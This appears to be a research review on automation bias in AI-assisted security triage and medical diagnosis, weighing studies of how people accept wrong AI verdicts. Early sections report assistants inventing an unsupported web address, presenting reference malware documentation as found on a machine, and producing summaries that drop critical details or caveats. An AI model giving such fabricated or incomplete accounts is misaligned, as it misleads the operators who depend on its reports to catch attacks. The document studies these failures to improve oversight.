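Much of the information needed to judge an alert is never recorded where a tool could find it. The assistant in Banstola and colleagues' university SOC labelled 40 of 108 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were triggered by a connection to a service that gives outsiders a route to a private computer. Such a connection would look suspicious in many companies, but the analysts knew it was ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. On 12 tickets, they also had to add details such as the device or its user by hand because the assistant's searches had found nothing. Nobody independently re-examined the analysts' verdicts, so they do not prove that the alerts were harmless.

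The lack of local knowledge made the assistant too cautious in these cases, but it can also make an answer too reassuring. Suppose the hospital's supplier always phones the IT desk before working at night, a habit that the day team knows but nobody has recorded. A member of that team would immediately suspect a login without a call. The assistant has no record of the habit, and a generalist in the second week of night duty may not have heard of it either. The same is true of maintenance work if the list of affected machines exists only on a whiteboard. The analysts in Banstola and colleagues' paper had enough experience of their own network to fill such gaps.

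### Invented details and missing lines

Language models sometimes state things that no source supports. One of the 108 tickets concerned a suspicious pattern in web addresses, and the assistant named an address that fitted the pattern but was not in the alert or any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst found out that the address was made up only by asking where it had come from.

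On another ticket, the assistant mistook background material for evidence. The alert linked to a description of known malware as documentation for the rule that had fired. The assistant reported this malware as if it were on the computer, although it also wrote in its draft that no matching activity had turned up there. An experienced analyst closed the ticket as harmless. A novice at the hospital who received such a report about a ward workstation might well isolate the workstation, and nurses would then lose access to the medication records.

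Two cases in 108 tickets is not many, but the analysts were experienced and chose which alerts to give the assistant. An invented detail is also most dangerous when it answers the question that worries the operator. If the assistant writes that the login "falls within the supplier's maintenance window" when no such window is on record, the generalist has no further reason to phone anyone, but an expert would want to see the record.

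Summaries can also mislead by what they leave out. Banstola and colleagues describe a study by Kramer and colleagues (2025) that examined how well language models summarise incidents, using 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by the models alone often omitted critical details or got facts wrong. When analysts and models worked together, the summaries took less effort and were more readable and consistent. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, also reports that the models in Kramer's study relied on human collaboration to produce effective results. A novice operator would find it hard to provide this help, because they may not recognise which missing details are critical.

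The Oslo system had a similar weak point. Its final step received only the summary from the step before, so a line missing from the summary could not affect the verdict. A generalist who reads the summary without opening the rows is in the same position. Suppose a wider search at the hospital returned 400 rows, one of which showed that the supplier's account had created a new administrator. An expert who skimmed the rows would probably stop at that line. A summary reporting "routine activity by the supplier's account" would be accurate about the other 399 rows but would leave out the new administrator.

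### Advice without the doubts

Models can also leave out warnings, particularly when someone asks what to do. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, business data in which two things occurred together but nothing showed that one caused the other. The models pointed out this limit in 91.7% to 100% of answers when asked to assess the evidence as academics would, but in 6.7% to 18.3% when the same data came with a request for practical help. Only one of the 200 answers to requests for a concrete recommendation or a rationale for one included the warning.

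These questions were about management, not alerts, but a novice on night duty is also likely to ask for a recommendation. An expert might first ask how strong the evidence is, and so learn of any doubts along with the advice.

Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the warning returned in 71.4% to 100% of cases. However, asking an assistant to check its work can also introduce more errors than it corrects. In one of five approaches tested by Tsegai and colleagues, the agent reviewed and revised its own decision, which corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into errors. In another, it first wrote and answered checking questions, which corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. In these reviews, the agent often reinterpreted the evidence already in the conversation without fetching any more.

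The two findings are compatible. In all of Okumura's scenarios, the evidence was too weak for a causal claim, so more caution was always an improvement. The request also specified the weakness to look for. Tsegai's agents had to decide between an attack and a false alarm, so a changed answer could be better or worse. A generalist who types "Are you sure?" identifies no weakness and adds no evidence. An expert would ask whether the workstation was still sending records at 2.40, which the assistant can answer only by running another search.

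## Why people accept wrong advice

Wrong advice does harm only when someone acts on it. In the hospital example, the generalist could have checked the assistant's advice before closing the alert, but approving it took only one click. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, long before language models existed. Many later experiments come from medicine, where researchers can give doctors deliberately wrong advice and see how many follow it.

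### How checking stops

Two reviews supply much of the theory. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained automation bias mainly in terms of attention. Goddard and colleagues (2012) gathered evidence from health care and other fields and listed factors that may worsen the bias, including inexperience with the task, mental load, trust in the system and interface design. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) draw on both reviews in *Stuck on Suggestions*, an experiment with pathologists, but note that later research has not settled how consistently these factors matter.

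When an assistant supplies a conclusion, a busy person can attend to something else. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that people given automated cues are less likely to look for other evidence or to work through all the evidence they have. The generalist reads "probably harmless" and moves on to the next alert without reading the log rows. Fatigue and competing tasks make this more likely, according to *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*. But Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found this bias in people with only one task, so a heavy workload cannot be the whole explanation.

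Even people who open the evidence may not take it in. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes experiments in which people followed wrong advice after looking at enough information to see that it was wrong. So a supervisor who sees that an operator opened the log can't conclude that the operator checked the advice against it.

Checking also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. In *Check the box!*, a study of hiring, the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified the AI's output.

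A simple comparison shows why a novice has less reason to make the effort. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, q the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the harm the error would do, and c the cost of checking. The check is worth making when

p × q × L > c.

Accepting advice can be a reasonable habit for operators who cannot interpret the evidence, even if they never calculate the benefit of checking. If an assistant is wrong once in 50 answers, an expert who would notice half of its errors prevents one mistake per 100 checks, while a novice who would notice a tenth of them prevents one per 500 and probably takes longer over each check. Telling novices to be more careful may therefore achieve little.

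Past success lowers people's estimate of how likely an assistant is to be wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A better aid may still reduce mistakes overall because it fails less often, but its users are less likely to catch the failures that remain. A novice's estimate can also become too low because only the errors that come to light count against the assistant. If it wrongly dismisses an intrusion and nobody notices, the novice counts that as a correct answer.

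People can see the harm, L, as somebody else's concern when responsibility feels shared. Parasuraman and Manzey suggested that people who share a task with an automated aid may put in less effort, as people sometimes do when working in a group. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that software meant as an extra safeguard can replace the clinician's own search for errors. The generalist may similarly feel that the assistant has already investigated the login and that the day shift will review it anyway. The evidence for this explanation is less direct, although Bengio and colleagues report that automation bias appears to vary in strength with accountability.

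These explanations could also apply to advice from a human. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which researchers told physicians that the same wrong advice came from either an AI system or a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The difficulty of judging advice may therefore matter more than trust in computers specifically.

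### Wrong advice in breast imaging

The best-known figures come from Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Sánchez summarises. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had simulated the product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

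*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training. The residents read descriptions of 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation. Each case had two versions, one in which the estimate agreed with expert opinion and one in which it was wrong, and each resident saw only one version. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

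| Readers | Decision | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | BI-RADS rating | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | BI-RADS rating | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | BI-RADS rating | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | Next step for the patient | 77.3% | 45.3% |
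| Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | Next step for the patient | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The drops in radiologists' scores that Dratsch and colleagues report probably overstate the harm that wrong advice did. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear that the higher scores are for cases with correct suggestions, and radiologists reading the same images unaided might have scored somewhere in between. Sánchez adds that the error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than in systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced specialists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

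Other studies confirm that bad advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below its baseline. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of real patients in which software had misread electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the misreading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the error led to unnecessary drugs.

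Among Atman and colleagues' residents, the early-stage group was much easier to mislead than the advanced group. For patients with cancer, early-stage residents chose the right next step in 23 of 25 decisions when the AI's risk estimate was right, but in only 12 of 25 when it was wrong. Their median confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, fell from 4 for correct estimates to 3 for wrong ones, which suggests that they had some doubts. The advanced residents' median fell from 5 to 1. Even when the AI was right, the early-stage residents put only 44% of the cancers in the correct BI-RADS group, so some of their mistakes reflect a lack of skill and not the AI's influence.

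The residents in Atman and colleagues' study resisted wrong advice better than Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced radiologists, and the tasks probably explain much of the difference. The residents could compare the risk estimate with a written description of the findings, and the wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the right ones. The radiologists had to interpret the images themselves, which leaves more room for doubt. Atman and colleagues' study is also small. ChatGPT wrote its cases, and two radiologists set the correct answers by consensus.

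*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed scans for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's blood vessels) with and without AI markings. The mammography figures lack this unaided comparison. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as normal when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 with the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers in each group, one or two unusual people could account for much of the pattern, but it is consistent with the other findings.

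Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 breast-screening cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary screening. But the absence of a prompt still led these professionals to miss cancers they would otherwise have found.

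### What fluent language adds

A mark on a scan gives only a conclusion, while a language model also gives reasons, usually in confident prose. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested wrong advice from a language model in a randomised trial of 44 physicians, which Sánchez also reviews. One group had access to the model's unmodified suggestions on six written cases. For the other group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult the model.

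Participants who received the errors reasoned less accurately, so the course had not fully protected them. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also can't show whether fluent language made the errors more persuasive, because no group received the same errors in a plainer form.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the language itself. They showed 301 people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The multiple-choice questions covered academic and professional subjects that most participants did not know well, so their position was similar to a novice operator's. The short-answer questions were trivia.

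The researchers also measured the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer compared with the other options. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

They then compared people and models on calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that answers rated 80% likely to be correct are correct about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to rate correct answers higher than wrong ones. An operator needs both. Someone who knows that an assistant is right 80% of the time, and trusts every answer to that degree, is well calibrated but cannot tell which answers to check.

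People who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right, and the models' own confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that less certain answers also sounded less certain, people overestimated accuracy less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

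These experiments are good evidence that an answer's length and stated confidence affect how much people believe it, but they probably exaggerate how much people usually overestimate a model's accuracy. They used questions chosen from across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and someone used to better answers would guess too high. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are also now old. Participants only rated answers and did not have to act on one while a possible intruder was in the network.

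It is still largely a presumption that fluent language makes people act on wrong advice more often. Sánchez calls it a plausible concern that none of the studies in the review tested directly. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* repeats the warning that inexperienced learners may accept convenient, fluent answers too soon, but attributes it to viewpoint and survey papers. A direct test would show some operators a wrong verdict on an alert as a bare label and others the same verdict as a fluent paragraph, then compare how many in each group closed the alert. The paragraph might even help, because if it mentioned that the supplier had connected from a new address, the generalist would have something specific to ask about. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase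 trust in wrong recommendations.

### Where people resisted wrong advice

Several studies found much less acceptance of wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The specialists first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with predictions from a real AI system, about half of which were highly accurate. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, a specialist who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer that matched the AI's. In another 29, the AI's prediction led a specialist to correct a mistake.

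In many of the 560 assessments, this error could not have happened, because the AI was right or the specialist was already wrong. The rate among the rest must therefore be higher. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and the study had no second unaided round to show how many answers would have crossed the 25% line anyway.

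The same data also show a subtler influence. If I is a specialist's first estimate, A the AI's prediction and F the final estimate, the weight w given to the AI follows from

F = (1 − w)I + wA.

A specialist who first says 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI a weight of 0.5. When Rosbach and colleagues fitted a similar equation to all the estimates, the AI's weight was 0.44 and the weight of the specialists' own first estimates was 0.55. The specialists seldom reversed a decision, but on average they moved almost halfway towards the AI's prediction. This was often sensible, since their estimates became more accurate overall, but the AI still influenced them when it was wrong, though less strongly. A generalist might likewise still pass the login to the day team, but mark it as routine instead of urgent.

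A ten-second countdown raised the weight people gave the AI's advice from 0.41 to 0.48. The number of wrong reversals was the same with and without the countdown (19 of 280), but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. Participants had up to ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. For trials in which the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets and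 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

The adviser's testing also mattered more to the cadets, who changed their answer almost twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested. This description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better judgement. But the cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, identifying 77% correctly in practice rounds against the public's 52%, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but every cadet had attended the academy, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of its training.

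The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. In security work, an operator who dismisses a correct warning leaves the intruder in place. Participants gave their own answers before seeing any advice, which may have made them more willing to stand by their answers. Cognitive forcing relies on the same idea.

Participants' stake in the task may also matter. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks from their own field, and all four studies that found no automation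 bias used such experts and tasks.

This pattern fits the idea that people check more when the result matters to them, but it rests on few studies. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were also experts doing a familiar task. Neither the crowd workers nor the experts represent a generalist on night duty, who has a stake in the outcome but lacks the expertise.

Doctors do not simply copy a language model either. Sánchez reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the physicians with access had copied its answers, they should have scored much closer to 92%. The trial did not measure why they fell short, but they may have asked poor questions or rejected correct suggestions that conflicted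 with their first impression.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test in ordinary practice, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot called PreA. PreA asked about symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and tests, which the specialist read for about 15 seconds before the consultation. The researchers then tested whether a statistical classifier could identify from the specialists' notes which patients had used PreA. The classifier did little better than chance, which they took as compelling evidence that the 111 specialists had not directly adopted the chatbot's assessments.

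The result makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show that the specialists would have caught a wrong suggestion. PreA's diagnoses matched the specialists' in about two-thirds of cases and rarely conflicted with them. In most of the remaining cases, the specialist had written nothing to compare. As in Microsoft's trials, the researchers planted no errors that could have distinguished copying from independent judgement. The suggestions seem to have had some influence, since 63 of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

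### What experience protects against

Experience raises q, the chance that a check reveals the error. The advanced residents could reject a wrong risk estimate because they knew which findings suggest cancer. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, specialists' reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, a difference of about 0.18 between those with less than 5 years and those with more than 15. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the figure is weak evidence about beginners.

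Confidence does little to make up for inexperience. Specialists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. The novices in Microsoft's study also felt more capable with Copilot. An operator who sounds certain after consulting an assistant may have checked its answer or may only feel reassured by it.

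Long experience protects people less when the evidence is ambiguous or the aid misses something. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were wrong in more than half of the cases with bad advice, and professional screening readers missed cancers the AI had not marked. Warning people about the aid may not solve the problem. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

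Knowing about AI is also different from knowing the task. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had taken a course on AI, but wrong suggestions still misled them. In Kahn and colleagues' analysis of trials with wrong advice, people's knowledge and experience of AI did not predict whether they followed the advice, once the analysis accounted for which group they belonged to.

In security, experience of attacks and experience of the organisation protect against different errors. An analyst with ten years in the field who joined the hospital last week would think of a stolen password, but would not know that the supplier usually phones first. A long-serving IT generalist might notice the missing call but overlook a new administrator account. A novice may notice neither the missing call nor the new account. Months of using an assistant that is usually right will not teach the novice about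 attacks or the organisation, but will make the assistant's advice easier to accept.

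## When the assistant says an attack is harmless

An operator who wrongly isolates a machine soon hears from its users, but one who wrongly closes an alert may never learn of the mistake. Results from a Microsoft trial suggest that a wrong "harmless" verdict misleads analysts more than a wrong "malicious" one.

### The phishing triage trial

Many organisations let employees report suspicious emails, and security analysts then pick out the real attacks. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, James Bono of Microsoft tested an AI product that does this sorting. The agent normally closes the reports it classifies as harmless, but in the trial it only gave advice.

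The test used 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors to see how people would respond. Bono labeled ten malicious emails "harmless" and five harmless ones "malicious". Each false verdict came with an explanation written for another email, but it did not obviously contradict the email shown. For example, an attack posing as a message from Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

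Each of the 167 professional analysts classified 25 emails. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could open its explanations. Another 52 worked without the agent and received their emails in random order. The other 59 saw no verdicts, but the agent had sorted their queue without their knowledge. The sorted queues began with five emails flagged as malicious, one of them wrongly, followed by 20 cleared as harmless, one of them wrongly.

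| Email | Judged malicious by analysts who saw verdicts | Judged malicious by analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly flagged | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 14% | 35% |
| Attack, wrongly cleared | 54% | 83% |

Analysts who saw the verdicts missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly cleared, while analysts without the agent missed 17%. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had a smaller effect (54% against 48%), which was not statistically significant. Analysts who saw the verdicts also spent longer on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9 for the other analysts. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but they match its totals only if they are minutes.) Bono concludes that the analysts who saw the verdicts were not simply approving the agent's "malicious" ones.

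Each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared attack, so the percentages mean that about 26 of 56 people missed it with the verdict and 9 of 52 without. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect of wrong "malicious" verdicts is much less certain. A rough calculation puts it anywhere from 13 percentage points fewer false alarms to 25 more, so the trial does not show that people resist these verdicts. However, the results for correct verdicts add evidence that "harmless" verdicts influence people more than "malicious" ones. A correct "harmless" verdict changed the share of emails judged malicious by 21 points, and a correct "malicious" verdict changed it by only 6.

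### Why "harmless" had more influence

Bono told the analysts who saw the assistant's verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "harmless" ones were correct. Analysts who found nothing suspicious in an email the assistant had cleared had good reason to accept the verdict. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Based on the stated accuracy alone, they could expect 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 points for calling a cleared email harmless and 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 for calling it malicious. Their pay also depended on speed, which gave them another reason to move on.

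But the verdict was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. A standard measure of how well people tell two kinds of case apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of attacks judged malicious, F is the share of harmless emails judged malicious, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. For the cleared emails, d′ was about 1.3 among analysts without the agent and 1.2 among those who saw the verdicts. The verdicts made analysts less willing to call an email malicious, but apparently no better at telling attacks from harmless messages.

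The explanations may also have contributed. One "malicious" verdict in the paper cites a fake DocuSign notification with a link to the wrong domain, which an analyst can check directly. A sample "harmless" verdict mostly lists what the analysis did not find. To refute it, an analyst would have to search the whole email for something the agent missed. Liu and Gao's language models had similar difficulty with false assurances about program code.

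The order of the emails is another possible cause. Analysts with the verdicts reached the cleared emails last, when they may have been tired or no longer expecting an attack. Results for the 59 analysts who had a sorted queue without verdicts could show how much the order mattered, but the paper does not give their error rates for each kind of email.

The university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied shows signs of the same pattern. Analysts there downgraded 8 of the assistant's 30 "malicious" verdicts but closed all 38 alerts with a "harmless" verdict as harmless. Banstola and colleagues say the corrections seem to ease the concern about overtrust, but they don't show whether an analyst would notice an attack that the assistant wrongly cleared. All 38 "harmless" verdicts may have been right, since most alerts are false alarms.

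### Should people review the cleared emails?

Analysts usually agree with the agent's "harmless" verdicts, so Bono argues that asking them to read the cleared emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection. Bono recommends that the agent close these emails and that people review only the flagged ones.

Microsoft's generally available product already works this way. According to Microsoft's documentation, a preview version also handles some cloud and identity alerts, including signs of password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. The phishing trial did not test those alerts. If the hospital used such an agent for remote logins, the generalist might never see the alert about the supplier's account.

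Bono estimates that, with a perfect agent and about 12% of reports malicious, analysts would identify 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as they would without the agent. About 83% of that gain would come from skipping the emails the agent clears, and the rest from its verdicts and explanations. But attacks found per minute doesn't account for missed attacks, so an agent that flagged only the ten most obvious attacks could score very well.

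The evidence on protection is weaker. A perfect agent would clear no attacks, but the test emails contained only 11. An agent that misses one attack in five would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time. In Microsoft's own measurements on large samples, the agent's precision (the share of flagged emails that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that it flags) were both close to 80%.

With both at 80%, analysts who reviewed only flagged emails would catch 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for analysts without the agent. After adjustment for experience, the estimated loss was 4 percentage points and not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the time savings did not reduce protection. But a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss, and 4 points is more than the 3-point margin that the paper gives as an example of an acceptable change. Reviewing the cleared emails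 was also useful, since analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict still caught the attack 54% of the time.

### Four ways to divide the work

The trial's figures allow a rough comparison of four policies. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious. With 80% recall, the agent flags 96 of the attacks and clears the other 24. With 80% precision, those 96 attacks are 80% of the emails it flags, so it flags 120 in total, 24 of them harmless. It clears the remaining 880 emails, of which 24 are attacks and 856 are harmless.

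The table applies the analysts' error rates to these groups.

| Policy | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Review only flagged emails | 12% × 96 + 24 ≈ 36 | 54% × 24 ≈ 13 |
| Review everything, with verdicts shown | 12% × 96 + 46% × 24 ≈ 23 | 54% × 24 + 14% × 856 ≈ 133 |
| Work without the agent | 18% × 96 + 17% × 24 ≈ 21 | 48% × 24 + 35% × 856 ≈ 311 |
| Review everything, with verdicts hidden on cleared emails | 12% × 96 + 17% × 24 ≈ 16 | 54% × 24 + 35% × 856 ≈ 313 |

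When analysts see every one of the agent's verdicts, they raise fewer than half as many false alarms as they do without the agent and miss about the same number of attacks. They miss about 7 more of the attacks that the agent cleared but 6 fewer of those it flagged.

The best choice depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Let k be the harm of one missed attack divided by the harm of one false alarm, so that a policy's total harm is

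k × attacks missed + false alarms.

Reviewing everything with verdicts shown catches 13 more attacks than reviewing only the flagged emails but raises 120 more false alarms, so it is better if k is above about 9. Hiding the verdicts on cleared emails catches another 7 attacks and adds 180 false alarms, which is worthwhile if k is above about 26. Working without the agent is never the best choice on these figures, because hiding the verdicts misses fewer attacks with almost the same number of false alarms. However, that advantage comes from the difference between the 88% and 82% detection rates for flagged attacks, which was not statistically significant.

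The trial's scoring penalised a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm, which favours Bono's recommendation. In practice, the ratio of harm can be much higher. Blocking a harmless newsletter does almost no damage, while one stolen password can let ransomware into a hospital. The ratio is lower if a false alarm leads someone to isolate a ward workstation, or if a missed email is unlikely to do harm because the person who reported it was already suspicious.

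Reviewing the 880 cleared emails at about 1.8 minutes each would take 26 hours. If each false alarm takes half an hour to put right and this reading time is included, reviewing the cleared emails with verdicts shown is worthwhile only if k is above about 13, instead of 9.

Nobody has tested hiding verdicts only on cleared emails. The calculation assumes that analysts would judge these emails as they would without the agent, but they would soon realise that a missing verdict meant the agent had cleared the email. An organisation could avoid this by hiding all verdicts until the analyst had made a judgement, but it would then need to test whether analysts still caught 88% of the flagged attacks. The scoring also encouraged analysts to call doubtful emails malicious, so there may be too many false alarms for ordinary work.

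The planted errors may also have been easier to catch than real ones, because Bono put false verdicts on attacks that the agent had recognised. An attack that fools an agent may be harder for a person to spot too. Attacks that fool one AI system can also fool others. In Tsegai and colleagues' study, agents using five common ways of organising their reasoning all missed the same 26 of 225 attack alerts. Most of these attacks could be recognised, since the researchers' improved system passed 23 of them on to a person. But if people also struggle with the attacks that an agent misses, reviewing cleared emails will catch fewer attacks than the table suggests.

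If the organisation closes every cleared email unread, it also stops finding out how many attacks the agent misses. It could have analysts review a random sample without seeing the agent's verdicts, but the sample would need to be large. A sample of 100 from the 880 cleared emails in the example would contain only about three attacks.

### From chasing ghosts to missed attacks

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 experienced practitioners from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and security chiefs, held between January 2025 and April 2026. Earlier research on SOCs had mostly found complaints about false alarms, but these participants were more concerned that colleagues would rely too much on a language model and let a real attack through. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," said the security chief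 of a company with more than 150,000 employees.

Participants rated five risks of language models, and almost all gave over-reliance the highest rating. They attributed it mainly to human factors, such as time pressure, fatigue and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine shares the decision. One SOC manager said people skip a review because the tool has been working well, then skip another, until the model is making decisions and no one has noticed the change. A few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output.

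The interviews show what practitioners fear but don't measure how often attacks are missed. Thurner and colleagues chose the five risks and told participants that over-reliance could reduce necessary oversight, which may have made over-reliance seem more important. Participants also raised their own concerns before they saw the list.

Most participants wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to a person. For example, an agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that investigate security incidents, caught 461 of 475 attacks (97.1%) but also flagged 85 of 319 harmless cases. At those rates, it would flag about 351 of the 1,000 emails in the example. If analysts reviewed only these and responded as they did in the phishing trial, they would miss about 18 attacks and raise 127 false alarms. Both numbers are slightly lower than if they reviewed all 1,000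 emails with the less sensitive agent's verdicts shown, and they would read only about a third as many emails.

Reviewing the other 649 emails with verdicts shown would catch only about two more attacks and add 90 false alarms. The case for leaving an agent's cleared emails unread gets stronger as the agent catches more attacks. But the agent in *SIR-Bench* did not work on reported emails, and two-thirds of its flags in this example would be wrong. Bono's analysts had been told that 80% of flags were right, and people who find that most flags are wrong may check the next one less carefully.

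### Would novices respond in the same way?

Bono's 167 participants were professionals, although 44 had less than a year's experience. The least experienced analysts caught more attacks than the others, by 8 to 9 percentage points. Bono suggests that junior analysts get more practice because they spend more of their working day on reported phishing. They may also have called more emails malicious, which would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms. Either way, a hospital IT generalist may well be a novice at this task, unlike a junior analyst who sorts phishing reports every day.

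Only 11 of the least experienced analysts saw the verdicts, and the paper does not report separately how they responded to false ones. The four-policy comparison could give quite different results for novices. Hiding a "harmless" verdict helps only if people catch more attacks without it. If novices working alone missed half of the attacks the agent had cleared, they would do no better than the professionals who saw the false verdicts.

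The asymmetry did not appear in the closest test with untrained people. In one of two experiments in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), 363 members of the public each classified ten emails as fraudulent or legitimate. Most had help from an AI system that classified eight of the emails correctly but called one fraudulent email legitimate and one legitimate email fraudulent. People who saw only the system's verdicts were right 81% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time on the two emails the system got wrong. People without help were right 76% of the time overall.

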